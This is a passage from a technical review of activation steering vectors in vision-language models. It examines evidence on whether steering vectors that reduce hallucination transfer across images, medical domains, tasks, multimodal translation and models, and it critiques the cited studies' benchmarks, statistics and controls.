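| Optimised on one random image | 24.6% ± 2.0 | 9.4% ± 1.2 | 67.4% ± 2.7 |
| Optimised on the chosen image | 25.8% ± 0.6 | 7.4% ± 0.6 | 77.6% ± 1.0 |

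The second and third rows are the paper's evidence that a vector made for one image also works on others. The shared vector kept about a third of the per-image benefit (1.6 of 5.2 points), and the result depended heavily on which image was used to make it. If ±3.1 is a standard deviation and the scores are roughly normal, about three random images in ten would give a vector that increased hallucination. The per-image scores are identical to those the paper gives for the anchor without optimisation, so this comparison is weak evidence about optimised vectors. The paper does not compare its optimised vector with one optimised separately for each image.

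Optimisation made a much larger difference, even with a random example. These vectors lowered CHAIRi by 4.6 points, but they also lowered recall by 13.6 points. By Lee's estimate from the previous section, stopping captions early enough to lose that much recall would lower CHAIRi by 7 to 12 points. The vector from the chosen photograph lowered CHAIRi by 6.6 points and recall by 3.4, whereas early stopping with the same loss of recall would lower CHAIRi by only 2 to 3 points. So one vector can work on hundreds of new images, but whether it removes errors or just makes the model mention less depends largely on the example chosen.

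According to the paper, this kind of transfer requires the tasks to share "aligned semantic intent". For a benchmark on detecting abuse in memes, the paper optimised a second vector on a different example, which tests transfer of the method, not the vector. It did not try the hallucination vector on the memes, so it did not test transfer between tasks whose intent differs. It also gives no way to measure shared intent in advance.

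### New image domains

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) computed a direction from simple drawings and applied it to photographs. They showed Qwen2.5-VL 7B pictures of three coloured shapes and asked two questions about each picture, such as "How many shapes are red?" and "How many shapes are blue?" A red heart is relevant to the first question but not to the second. They subtracted the heart's hidden states under the second question from those under the first, and averaged these differences over many pictures to get a vector that marks an object as relevant. When the model was asked how many shapes were green, adding the vector to the hidden states of a blue cross could change the answer from 1 to 2.

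Vectors made from the drawings also changed answers about 100 COCO photographs, far more often than random vectors did. Song and colleagues had picked photographs with few, well-separated objects, and they chose the steering strength and layers using validation data for the photographs. They counted a test as successful if the vector changed a correct answer about an object they had selected into a particular wrong one. This is good evidence that the vectors represent much the same thing in drawings and photographs, but it does not show that they reduce hallucination in either.

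A test on medical images comes closer to that question. Software that drafts reports on chest X-rays often writes phrases such as "no interval change", although it has no earlier X-ray to compare with. These phrases come from the reports it was trained on. In MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection, over 76% of reports mention an earlier examination. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove these comparisons without removing the findings.

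The researchers start with pairs of reports on the same X-ray, one with comparisons and one without, and subtract the hidden states. A language model sorts the findings into groups such as "improved", "worsened" and "unchanged", and each group gives one principal component. The researchers then make these directions orthogonal to one another and average them, expecting the average to keep the comparison style that all the groups share and to cancel the clinical content. However, making the directions orthogonal removes from each one whatever it shares with those before it, including any shared style. A plain average would probably isolate the style better.

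The vector from MIMIC-CXR was tested on two other collections of chest X-rays, using BiomedGPT, a medical model. The detector score is a classifier's estimate of how likely a report is to mention an earlier examination. The last column measures agreement with the reference reports on 14 kinds of finding.

| Collection | Best site and strength | Detector score | Findings F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (source) | Attention outputs, 0.3 | 0.237 → 0.189 | 0.224 → 0.321 |
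| CheXpert Plus | Attention outputs, 0.5 | 0.223 → 0.153 | 0.303 → 0.323 |
| IU-Xray | All layers, 0.1 | 0.198 → 0.124 | 0.412 → 0.416 |

Li and colleagues call this zero-shot transfer, but the best steering site or strength differs for each collection. Steering the attention outputs worked best on the other two collections but lowered the detector score on IU-Xray by only 5%.

The evidence for IU-Xray is still fairly good, because a separate keyword count of hallucinated sentences fell by 41%. On CheXpert Plus, the same count fell by only 2% and the share of words in comparison phrases rose, so the lower detector score there may not reflect fewer hallucinations. It is also unclear where the vector came from, because it used only MIMIC-CXR according to the paper's results section, but pairs from all three collections according to its methods section. If the methods section is right, neither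 IU-Xray nor CheXpert Plus was a new domain.

The large rise in F1 on MIMIC-CXR is doubtful too. One variant, listed with a strength of zero, left both hallucination measures unchanged to four decimal places, yet its F1 was 0.295. Most of the apparent clinical improvement therefore came without any change in hallucination, which suggests that the researchers scored the steered and unsteered reports differently.

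The recipe had no effect on LLaVA-Med, another medical model. Li and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, but the model's unsteered reports already contained none of the comparison phrases they searched for, so there was almost nothing to remove.

Both studies provide evidence that a direction can work on a new kind of image after retuning. The X-ray test changes the hospital but keeps the type of image, the task and the error the same, so it does not show that a hallucination vector made from everyday photographs would work on X-rays.

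### From captions to yes-or-no answers

VTI tests transfer between tasks because it takes its language-model vectors from captions and uses them unchanged on every benchmark. Later experiments on LLaVA-1.5 reproduced its benefit for captions but not its gain on POPE, so a benefit for captions may not carry over to yes-or-no questions about the same kind of photograph.

OSGA's results look better. The paper reports that the vector learned from the giraffe captions raised LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy from 79.8% to 86.3% on COCO, from 79.1% to 85.1% on A-OKVQA and from 79.0% to 82.2% on GQA. The published COCO scores imply that the model recognised about 77% of present objects before and after steering, while wrong "yes" answers about absent objects fell from 17% to 5%. A general push towards "no" would also have lowered the share of present objects it recognised.

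Different decoding in the steered and unsteered runs could explain much of OSGA's reported gain. Su and colleagues measured 85.1% on COCO for the same unsteered model with greedy decoding, which would leave OSGA a gain of about one point. The unsteered recognition rates differ slightly between the three POPE splits, which would not happen with greedy decoding, so the model probably sampled those answers at random. The steered rates on COCO are the same on all three splits.

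The paper describes the gains on yes-or-no questions as relatively limited and warns that optimisation can easily overfit, so that the model always answers "yes" or always "no". It also gives no single layer and strength for all its benchmarks, so the POPE result may depend on retuning them.

### New visual skills

Some directions also help with tasks they were not learned from. In the WhatIfVis experiments, a direction learned mainly from questions about surroundings also helped with other question types. OSGA's vector, learned from one caption, raised LLaVA-1.5's score on MME's position questions from 128.3 to 160.0 out of 200, with smaller gains on existence, number and colour.

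Steering had narrower effects in other tests. In Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering, for example, vectors made only from questions about whether an object is present worked less well on questions about position and colour than vectors made from varied questions.

Liu and colleagues ran one of the stricter tests by choosing their settings on POPE and using them unchanged on AMBER, although their method scales down model components instead of adding a vector. Results on relations and attributes were mixed, but wrong "yes" answers about whether objects exist fell by 10% to 42% in four of the five models. InternVL3-14B gave 29% to 68% fewer wrong "yes" answers on the POPE splits but improved little on AMBER, so its success on POPE did not predict success on AMBER.

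Song and colleagues exchanged their vectors between three skills: counting, saying whether a shape is present, and naming the shape beside another one. Most exchanges worked on both drawings and photographs, though on photographs the vector from the same skill always worked best. On drawings, the only exchange that failed was using the vector from spatial questions for counting. The researchers again tuned strength and layers for each vector. Because large random vectors could also change "yes" to "no" or a count of 1 to 0, presumably by damaging the representation of the object, they kept every vector below the strength at which random ones began to change answers this way. This makes the successful exchanges more convincing.

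### The case against one global vector

In *MAST*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that a single average vector cannot serve several visual skills. They tested this on CV-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark with four tasks: identifying the spatial relation between objects, counting objects, judging which of two objects is closer to a third (distance), and judging which of two is closer to the camera (depth).

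Their method, also called MAST, needs 128 labelled examples for each task. For each example, it computes a difference vector, δ, by subtracting the average hidden state over a wrong answer from the average over the right one, much as Learn-to-Steer does.

MAST divides each task's examples into five clusters by the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer. It represents each cluster by its medoid, the example closest to all the others. For a new question q, it measures the cosine similarity between the question's hidden state and those of all 20 medoids, keeps the best three, and adds

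v = Σ w_c v_c

The weight w_c is larger for more similar clusters. The vector v_c mixes the medoid's own δ with a smoothed version based on the whole cluster. MAST adds v to every prompt token and every new token at one layer.

Accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 was as follows:

| Method | Relation | Count | Distance | Depth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 59.62% | 47.46% | 23.33% | 73.33% | 50.94% |
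| Random vector | 59.42% | 49.52% | 27.08% | 73.33% | 52.34% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 56.15% | 46.67% | 22.92% | 73.12% | 49.72% |
| Learn-to-Steer | 61.54% | 47.94% | 19.58% | 72.92% | 50.49% |
| MAST | 79.04% | 53.81% | 39.58% | 99.58% | 68.00% |

The random vector had a higher average than all six rival steering methods in the study, four of which are not in the table. This does not show that random steering helps, because most of the gain comes from about 18 extra correct answers on distance, and the standard error of an average is about one point. But since none of the rivals beat a random vector of similar size, a gain of a point or two reported without a random control is very weak evidence that a method works. MAST's gain of 17 points is far too large to dismiss in this way, though on Qwen2-VL it was only 3.4 points.

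Chen and colleagues attribute the average vector's failure to conflicting directions. The mean cosine similarity between a task's five medoids was 0.030 for distance and 0.055 for depth, so these directions were almost at right angles. It was higher for relations (0.223) and counting (0.356). These figures compare clusters within a task, so they do not measure conflict between different skills, such as distance and depth.

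Low similarity within a task does not rule out a good average either, because each medoid's δ comes from a single example. Suppose every example contains the same useful direction s plus its own unrelated noise:

δᵢ = s + nᵢ

A cosine of 0.03 between two examples then means that noise makes up 97% of the squared length of each. Averaging 128 examples divides the squared noise by 128, and the cosine between the average and s becomes

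√(0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97/128)) ≈ 0.89

Nearly orthogonal examples could therefore still produce a good global vector.

The average did fail in practice, but possibly for a simpler reason. Distance and depth questions have two options. If the answers used to make δ were option letters, as the scoring suggests, δ points from the wrong letter towards the right one, so it reverses when the right answer changes from A to B. Over a balanced set, these differences largely cancel, as they did in the average vector of the Learn-to-Steer experiments. If so, the table is good evidence against averaging right-minus-wrong answers, but much weaker evidence against other global vectors, such as one that compares hidden states with and without the image.

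### What MAST itself depends on

MAST's vectors contain information about right answers, which its selection step may pass on. If a new question resembles a labelled example whose answer was A, adding that example's δ pushes the model towards A. MAST would then work partly as a nearest-neighbour classifier, copying answers from similar solved questions.

Several results fit this explanation. On the validation questions, using the closest medoid instead of three raised accuracy on relations from 79% to 98%, and using 64 medoids per task raised it to 100%. Near-perfect scores are surprising for a 7-billion-parameter model that answered only 55% of the same questions correctly without steering. In the main test, the unsteered model scored 23% on distance, where guessing between two options would give 50%. Many of its replies may not have matched the expected format. A vector made from correctly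 formatted answers could fix that without improving the model's use of the image. Running MAST without the images would show how much of its gain depends on them.

As a control, Chen and colleagues made the vectors without labelled answers, using one instruction to ground the answer carefully in the image and another to ignore the image. This contrast is much closer to visual grounding than the original. With the other settings unchanged, steering reduced average accuracy on the validation questions from 47.30% to 22.01%, and accuracy on depth from 56.67% to 11.67%. The settings had been chosen for a different kind of vector, so a lower strength might have done less harm, but only the version of MAST made from labelled answers has worked.

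On POPE, Chen and colleagues tested transfer of the method by building a separate bank of vectors instead of reusing those from CV-Bench. They built it from 1,200 labelled POPE questions, grouped by the object in the question, and gained 0.7 to 1.1 points of accuracy on the three splits. But method transfer can fail when another group applies the method, even on a familiar benchmark. In the same experiments, Learn-to-Steer lowered average accuracy from 84.1% to 83.3%, although its developers had reported a gain of more than three points on POPE.

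The most direct test of using one skill's settings for another is in MAST-PR, an extension of MAST that amplifies different directions within the clusters for each task. MAST-PR raised LLaVA-1.5's average to 76.09%. With the weights chosen for distance, however, accuracy on depth questions was 12.08%, compared with 90.42% for normal MAST-PR and 99.58% for plain MAST. A setting tuned for one skill can therefore fail badly on another that seems closely related. But the distance weights amplify one direction at least a hundredfold, and that strength may account for much of the damage.

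All four CV-Bench tasks contributed labelled examples to MAST's bank, so its main results do not show whether it works on an unfamiliar skill. Building the bank from three tasks and testing on the fourth, with the layer and steering strength fixed beforehand, would test this. If accuracy rose on the fourth task, and rose less when the images were missing, MAST would be capturing something about using images that carries over between skills.

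## Whether steering towards the image helps multimodal translation

In multimodal translation, the text comes with an image that may resolve ambiguities in its meaning. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) improved such translation slightly by steering the model towards the text and away from the image. It did not test steering towards the image, and there are reasons to expect that this could make translations worse.

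When a model answers a question about a photograph, the image normally contains the whole answer. In translation, most of the evidence is in the source text, and the image can only help to choose between meanings that the text allows. For example, "mole" in the English sentence "We'll have to get rid of that mole" should be translated into French as *grain de beauté* if the photograph shows a dark spot on someone's skin, but as *taupe* if it shows a small animal on a lawn. The rest of the translation comes from the sentence alone. A vector that strengthened the influence of the image at the expense of the text could therefore help the model translate "mole" correctly but cause errors in the rest of the sentence.

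Most sentences can be translated without an image. In *VIDA*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for captions that do need one, using two collections that other researchers had built around ambiguity. Of 14,993 captions that matched their images, two language models agreed that only 2,500 were ambiguous without the picture. Even in these collections, a vector that acts on every sentence could harm about five captions for each one it could help.

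### What the translation scores measure

BLEU, the oldest of the common scores, counts how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the same for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to runs of four words. BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference.

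Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it", so a translator into English may need a photograph to choose between them. Suppose the photograph is the one of the woman in the park, and the reference translation is "She is sitting on the bench next to a bicycle."

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is sitting on the bench next to a bicycle. | 9/10 | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 1 | 88 |
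| She is sitting on the bench beside a bicycle. | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 0.89 | 59 |

The translation that gets the woman's sex wrong scores far higher than the correct one, which only replaces "next to" with "beside". (Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such differences partly average out.)

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to score a translation, given the source and a reference. It handles rewording better, but it does not receive the image, and one wrong word may hardly affect the score of a long sentence. Researchers often report both scores on Multi30K, a collection of translated image captions. Pan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which replacing or disturbing the images barely lowered translation quality, so a good score on a general test set is weak evidence that a model used the images.

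CoMMuTE, the benchmark that contains the sentence about the mole, tests the choice of meaning directly. Each ambiguous sentence comes with two images and two translations, and the model has to find the translation that matches the image more probable. The measure is perplexity, which is lower for more probable text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | image, source, earlier tokens))

T is the number of tokens in the translation. Suppose a model gives these values for the logarithm of perplexity:

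| Image | *grain de beauté* | *taupe* | Gap | Preferred translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot on skin | 1.00 | 1.20 | +0.20 | *grain de beauté* (right) |
| Animal on lawn | 1.10 | 1.15 | +0.05 | *grain de beauté* (wrong) |

The average gap, +0.125, is the model's preference for the skin meaning regardless of the image. The image moves the gap by 0.075 in either direction, too little to change the choice. If steering doubled the effect of the image and changed nothing else, the gaps would be +0.275 and −0.025, and the model would get both right. A model that ignores the image has the same gap for both images, so it gets one of the two right and scores 50%.

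CoMMuTE's weakness, as Pan and colleagues point out, is that the model only ranks two finished translations. A steering vector could improve the ranking and still make the model's own translations worse.

### A direction for trusting the text or the image

Zhang and colleagues began with a benchmark called MC², in which image and text disagree. In one item, the photograph shows a birthday cake shaped like a fire truck, the text describes a cake shaped like a police car, and the question asks what shape the cake is. The benchmark measures which source a model follows, so there is no right answer. Its 2,000 questions fall into eight groups, including colour, counting and sport. The researchers kept only questions that two older models could answer from either source alone, and every model they then tested was over 95% accurate when given only one source.

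The model chooses between two options and answers each question twice, with the options in a different order. If it picks the same letter both times, its answer counts for neither source. The summary score is

vision ratio = V / (V + T)

where V and T are the shares of answers that follow the image and the text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B followed the image on 52.2% of questions and the text on 35.4%, a vision ratio of 59.6%. Most models leaned the other way. LLaVA-1.5 13B followed the text on 81.3% of questions.

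To find a direction for this preference, the experimenters gave the model the same input with two different instructions, one to answer from the text and one to answer from the image. Their direction, u, is the average difference between the hidden states at the last token (text minus image) over many questions. They chose a layer where this difference was large and varied little between questions, which for Qwen2.5-VL meant one of layers 20 to 23. They then rescaled u to the average length of a hidden state:

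s = u × (average |h_text|) / |u|

Adding s steers towards the text, and subtracting it steers towards the image. This is a large edit, since adding s to a hidden state of the same length and at right angles to it turns the state by 45 degrees.

Steering raised the share of questions on which Qwen2.5-VL followed the text from 35.4% to 63.6%, while the instruction alone raised it only to 37.7%. The share reached 76.0% at 1.5 times the normal steering strength, but fell to 45.8% at twice the strength and 7.8% at three times. When LLaVA-OneVision 7B was steered towards the image, its share of image answers already fell at 1.5 times the normal strength, from 57.1% to 32.6%, and at twice the strength the model had largely lost the ability to produce language. The method failed on LLaVA-1.5 7B, which follows the two instructions too poorly to give a usable direction.

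The experimenters also made eight vectors, each from one group of questions, and applied each to the whole benchmark. On Qwen2.5-VL, every vector raised the share of text answers from the unsteered 35.4%, with results ranging from 47.4% for the vector from counting questions to 70.0% for the vector from questions about people's feelings. The vectors therefore transferred between kinds of question, although every question had the same format of two conflicting sources.

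Steering can change which source a model prefers without improving its judgement about which to trust. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) steers modality preference in a similar way and finds that stronger steering consistently moves a model towards the text. But steering that reduces an excessive preference for the image with one input order can worsen an existing preference for the text with the other.

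### When distrusting the text is right

On hallucination, Zhang and colleagues steered towards the image. They used PhD, a benchmark that puts misleading or irrelevant text in front of a question about a photograph. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2-VL 7B with misleading text:

| Method | Attribute | Feelings | Position | Counting | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
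| Instruction to use the image | 14.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.5% | 25.0% | 9.8% |
| Steered towards the image | 10.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 5.0% | 51.5% | 18.4% |

Accuracy tripled, but about 70% of the improvement came from object questions, and attribute and counting questions did not improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one global vector cannot supply the fine detail that attribute questions need. With irrelevant text, average accuracy rose from 27.6% to 36.1%, only slightly above the instruction's 34.5%. LLaVA-OneVision improved by similar amounts.

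These errors have a different source from most in earlier sections. In the park example, the false dog comes from the language prior, whereas on PhD a false statement in the prompt misleads the model. The best policy on PhD is to distrust the text, but a translator can't do that because it has to translate the text.

### The translation test

For translation, Zhang and colleagues used AmbigCaps, a collection of captions in English and Turkish whose ambiguities, according to Pan and colleagues, mostly concern gender and pronouns. They steered Qwen2.5-VL 7B towards the text and measured BLEU:

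| Method | English to Turkish | Turkish to English |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 8.92 | 18.56 |
| Instruction to rely on the image | 8.21 | 16.09 |
| Instruction to rely on the text | 9.45 | 18.98 |
| Steered towards the text | 10.22 | 19.89 |

Steering gained 1.30 points in one direction and 1.33 in the other. The 1.33 is the margin over the unsteered model, not over the strongest baseline as the paper describes it. Steering gained 0.77 and 0.91 points over the instruction to rely on the text.

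Zhang and colleagues steered the model towards the image to reduce hallucination, but towards the text for multimodal translation. This difference is easy to miss because the abstract lists the two tasks together among those that improve, and the plain-language summary of *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, the version for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, refers to making the model rely on "the desired source of information". Zhang and colleagues say they chose the text because the image can mislead the translator, and relying on it too much adds extra objects and details to the translation. When translating the sentence about the mole, for instance, a model that relied too much on the photograph might mention the lawn.

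The closest evidence on steering towards the image comes from the instruction to rely on it, which lowered BLEU by 0.7 points for translation into Turkish and by 2.5 points into English. The loss was larger into English even though pictures should help more there, because the translator has to choose between "he" and "she", which are both *o* in Turkish. However, an instruction can work differently from a vector, and BLEU does not show what went wrong. The model may have chosen more pronouns correctly but lost more points by describing things that the source does not mention.

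The same gap in the measurement makes the gain from steering towards the text hard to interpret. If the unsteered model was adding details from the photographs, the vector may have stopped it, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The vector could just as well have made the model follow the wording of the source more closely, which raises BLEU, while getting more pronouns wrong. Scores of 9 and 19 are low, so most of the possible improvement is unrelated to ambiguity. Counting the correct pronouns and the words with no basis in the source would distinguish these cases.

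The experiment also has no run with wrong images. If the vector works by reducing the image's influence, swapping the images should change the translations less after steering than before. There is no comparison with a random vector of the same length either, which matters for an edit this large.

Even if we read this as a result about steering towards the text, it seems to show that the method transfers to translation, not that the vector does. The paper reports separate times for computing the direction on MC² and on PhD, which suggests that each dataset has its own vector. It doesn't show that a vector made to reduce hallucination works unchanged in translation. Such a vector might well lower the translation score, because the vectors that succeeded at the two tasks point in opposite directions.

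### How much the right image adds

VIDA shows how much a better-aimed steering vector could gain. It contains 2,500 English sentences with images and Chinese translations. Two native speakers checked every translation and rewrote those that failed to resolve the ambiguity. The main measure is the share of sentences in which the model translates every marked ambiguous expression correctly, as judged by a Qwen3-8B language model fine-tuned for the task. Pan and colleagues checked this judge against a second one built on Llama 3.1, which gave similar scores.

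They then tested whether the right image matters by removing it or replacing it with a random one:

| Model | Image | COMET | All ambiguities resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Right | 84.8 | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Random | 82.3 | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Right | 86.4 | 46.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 84.6 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Random | 84.6 | 36.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Right | 85.5 | 44.5% |
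| Gemma 4 26B | None | 84.0 | 36.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Random | 83.6 | 34.4% |

Without an image, Qwen3.5-27B kept about four fifths of its score, presumably because the more common meaning is often right. The right image added 8.4 points, but more than half of the sentences still contained a mistake. That leaves room for improvement, though some of these errors may come from poor perception or a lack of vocabulary, which steering cannot fix.

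Zhang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-VL 7B towards the text. Without steering, that model resolved 7.7 points more sentences on VIDA with the right image than with a random one. Their vector reduces the influence of the image, so although it raised BLEU on AmbigCaps, it could lower accuracy on sentences like the one about the mole. Running it on VIDA would show whether it does.

Pan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments show how far BLEU can depart from success on ambiguous sentences. They trained InternVL3-8B in two ways, with translations alone and with translations preceded by written reasoning about the image:

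| Version of InternVL3-8B | BLEU | COMET | All ambiguities resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.0 | 84.5 | 39.8% |
| Trained on translations | 49.2 | 85.6 | 43.8% |
| Trained on reasoning and translations | 47.6 | 85.9 | 48.8% |

Training with reasoning gave the lowest BLEU but resolved by far the most ambiguities correctly. The three versions were in the right order by COMET score here, but not on the part of the test that most resembled the training data, which was mainly ambiguous words. There, training with reasoning resolved slightly more sentences than training on translations alone (51.4% against 50.2%) but had a lower COMET score (86.4 against 87.3). The 1.3-point BLEU gain from steering therefore shows very little about whether the model chose the right meanings.

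The hardest part of VIDA contains 256 sentences with collective nouns, where the translator has to use the image to replace a general word with a specific one. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 each resolved at most 16% of these. Training with reasoning raised InternVL3-8B from 12.2% to 32.5% and Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 12.2% to 27.5%, although the training data contained no sentences from this group. Training on translations alone raised both only to about 15%.

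This suggests that some of the original errors were failures to use the image, which are the errors steering is most likely to fix. But the trained models could write out what they saw before translating, and adding a steering vector doesn't give a model that extra step. A fair test would compare the steered model with an unsteered one told to describe the relevant part of the image first.

### Steering only the sentences that need it

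If one sentence in six needs the image, a useful method has to leave the other five alone. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AMPS*, adjust the strength of modality steering to each input. They test it only on MC², not on translation, and say they aim to control preference rather than improve performance on other tasks.

They start from the idea that inputs differ in how much steering they can take. They steered Qwen2.5-VL 7B with increasing strength on 100 questions and found that, beyond a certain strength, its replies became repetitive, meaningless or empty. Replies broke down more easily when the image and text conflicted sharply.

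AMPS estimates how much each source contributes to the model's prediction. It adds noise to the stored keys and values of the image tokens, then does the same for the text tokens. For each source m, it computes

C_m = average of |gradient of D|² / D

where D is the cross-entropy between the original and the disturbed predictions, and the gradient shows how strongly D responds to the stored values. The image's share is r = C_image / (C_image + C_text).

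The method then trains a small network, as in Learn-to-Steer, to predict a scaled steering vector from the hidden state. According to the paper's formulas, the target is

v = (1 + γ) × (h_image − h_text)

γ = 1 + β(r − r̄)/r̄

where r̄ is the average share for that type of question and β sets how much the strength varies. With β = 1 and r̄ = 0.5, an input with r = 0.6 gets 2.2 times the raw difference, and one with r = 0.4 gets 1.8 times.

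Steering towards the image with AMPS raised Qwen2.5-VL 7B's share of image answers from 42.0% to 73.0%, compared with 54.0% for Learn-to-Steer. The two methods were almost level when steering towards the text, at 80.2% for AMPS and 78.7% for Learn-to-Steer. Part of AMPS's lead on image answers could come from stronger steering alone, because by these formulas its average target is twice as long as the unscaled one. But when Huang and colleagues compared the methods over a range of strengths, AMPS still did better and failed less often. The scores appear to cover all 2,000 questions in MC², and Huang and colleagues mention no separate set for training the network, so the network may have been trained on the test questions.

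The formula has a further problem for translation. If the image has no influence on the translation of a plain sentence, then r = 0. With β = 1, γ is also zero and the sentence still receives the full raw difference, whereas a method suited to translation would apply none of it.

*Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) comes closer to this. Its adaptive method strengthens the chosen source when it detects a conflict between image and text, and keeps most of the benefit of using both when they agree. But an ambiguous sentence does not conflict with its image. "We'll have to get rid of that mole" fits the photograph of the skin and the photograph of the lawn equally well, so neither would trigger a conflict detector.

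Zhang and colleagues tried another way to choose a source automatically. They measured how much the probability of the answer fell when they removed the image and when they removed the text, and treated the source with the larger drop as the reliable one. On a version of MC² in which one source was poor, this method picked the right source 85.3% of the time, and steering towards the chosen source raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 49.1% to 58.2%. In translation, removing the source text would nearly always lower the probability more than removing the image, so the method would choose the text for almost every sentence, including the ambiguous ones.

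A better signal would be the effect of the image on each word, which TLVS, the token-by-token method described earlier, already measures. In the French sentence about the mole, the image should change the probability of *taupe* a great deal and that of *il va falloir* ("we'll have to") hardly at all, so TLVS would concentrate its steering on *taupe*. But, as noted earlier, it steers least where the model ignores the image. Detecting ambiguity from the text alone, as Pan and colleagues did with two language models, avoids that problem. It would also allow a simpler safeguard, translating unambiguous sentences without the image or the vector.

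### An experiment that could settle it

A vector that really improves the use of images in translation should help with ambiguous sentences when the image is right, give no benefit when the image is unrelated, and leave plain sentences as they were. Other kinds of vector would leave different patterns:

| Effect of the vector | Ambiguous sentence, right image | Ambiguous sentence, unrelated image | Plain sentence |
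|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of the image | More correct | No change | No change |
| Stronger preference for common meanings | May improve | May improve | Little change |
| More faithful translation in general | May improve | May improve | Better |
| Description of the image in place of translation | Mixed | Worse | Worse |

The second and third rows show why the test needs an unrelated image. As in the earlier test without images, only the part of the gain that disappears with the wrong image counts as better use of the image. Before steering, Qwen3.5-27B scores 46.5% with the right images and 36.1% with random ones. If steering raised both scores by six points, none of the gain would count.

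CoMMuTE allows a stricter test, because its second image supports the other meaning. When the photograph changes from the skin to the lawn, the steered model should switch from *grain de beauté* to *taupe*. The experimenter should also let the model write its own translations, since a model that ranks two given translations more accurately may not write better ones.

For the plain sentences, COMET can detect a general loss of quality, and a count of details that appear only in the image can detect image description added to the translation. Both checks matter because a small loss on these sentences could outweigh the benefit. If one sentence in six is ambiguous and steering corrects 6% of those, it corrects one sentence in every hundred. Spoiling 1.2% of the plain sentences would cancel that gain.

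VIDA is large enough for this experiment. Its test portion has about 1,150 sentences, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.5 points for a single accuracy score. Another 1,352 sentences can be used to choose the layer and strength. To separate vector transfer from method transfer, the test would be run twice, once with a vector made from captions or yes-or-no questions and once with a vector recomputed from translation examples.

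## Whether vectors carry over to other models and languages

A steering vector is meaningful only in the model it came from. Models differ in hidden-state size and layer count, as noted in the first section, and they also learn different coordinates, so the same position in the hidden state stands for something different in each model.

In the toy model from that section, v = (−1, 1) lowers P("dog") for the park photograph from 0.73 to 0.27. Suppose a second model makes the same calculation but lists the logits for "dog" and "no dog" in the opposite order. Its hidden state for the photograph is (1, 2), so it also gives "dog" a probability of 0.73. Adding the same v moves the state to (0, 3) and raises P("dog") to 0.95. The vector that lowers P("dog") to 0.27 in the second model is (1, −1). More generally, if the second model's hidden state is Rh whenever the first model's is h, where R is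 a rotation or a reflection, its steering vector has to be Rv.

R, the map from one model's coordinates to the other's, is easier to find when the models are related. A vision-language model built from a text-only model may keep that model's coordinates, in which case the vector can be reused unchanged. Unrelated models need an explicit map. Repeating the whole procedure in the new model avoids the need for one, but this is method transfer, since it produces a new vector instead of reusing the old one.

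### From a text-only model to its multimodal version

Developers usually build a vision-language model by training an existing text-only model, its backbone, to accept images. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes making vectors from the backbone alone and adding them to the finished vision-language model. The paper reports gains of up to 7.3 percentage points on spatial relations and 3.3 on counting in CV-Bench, and up to 34.2 points on counting in CLEVR, which asks about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

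The models were PaliGemma2 3B and 10B, whose backbones are Gemma 2 models, and Idefics3 8B, built on Llama 3.1. For each concept, the researchers collected 20 sentences and marked one word in each, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table" or "three" in "There are three apples in the basket". Their most successful kind of vector, mean shift, is

v = (average h over marked words) − (average h over other words in the same sentences)

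They also made vectors from sparse-autoencoder features and linear classifiers. They added each vector at one layer, to the image tokens, the question tokens or both. They chose the layer and strength on 500 to 600 CV-Bench questions per task and tested on another 150. For vectors of length 1, they tried strengths from 10 to 60 in PaliGemma2 but only from 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, whose hidden-state vectors are much shorter. A strength that suits one model can therefore be 50 times too large for another.

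The table compares mean shift, with the best choice of tokens, with the best of 30 written instructions:

| Model | Spatial: unsteered | Instruction | Mean shift | Counting: unsteered | Instruction | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2 3B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 83.3% | 59.3% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| PaliGemma2 10B | 79.3% | 77.3% | 83.3% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| Idefics3 8B | 73.3% | 75.3% | 80.7% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 60.7% |

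The 3.3-point counting gain came from a sparse-autoencoder vector, although the abstract attributes it to mean shift. Mean shift improved counting by at most 2.7 points, or four more correct answers out of 150, which could easily be chance. The spatial gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear in all three models. On PaliGemma2 10B, however, the other two kinds of vector did not improve spatial accuracy.

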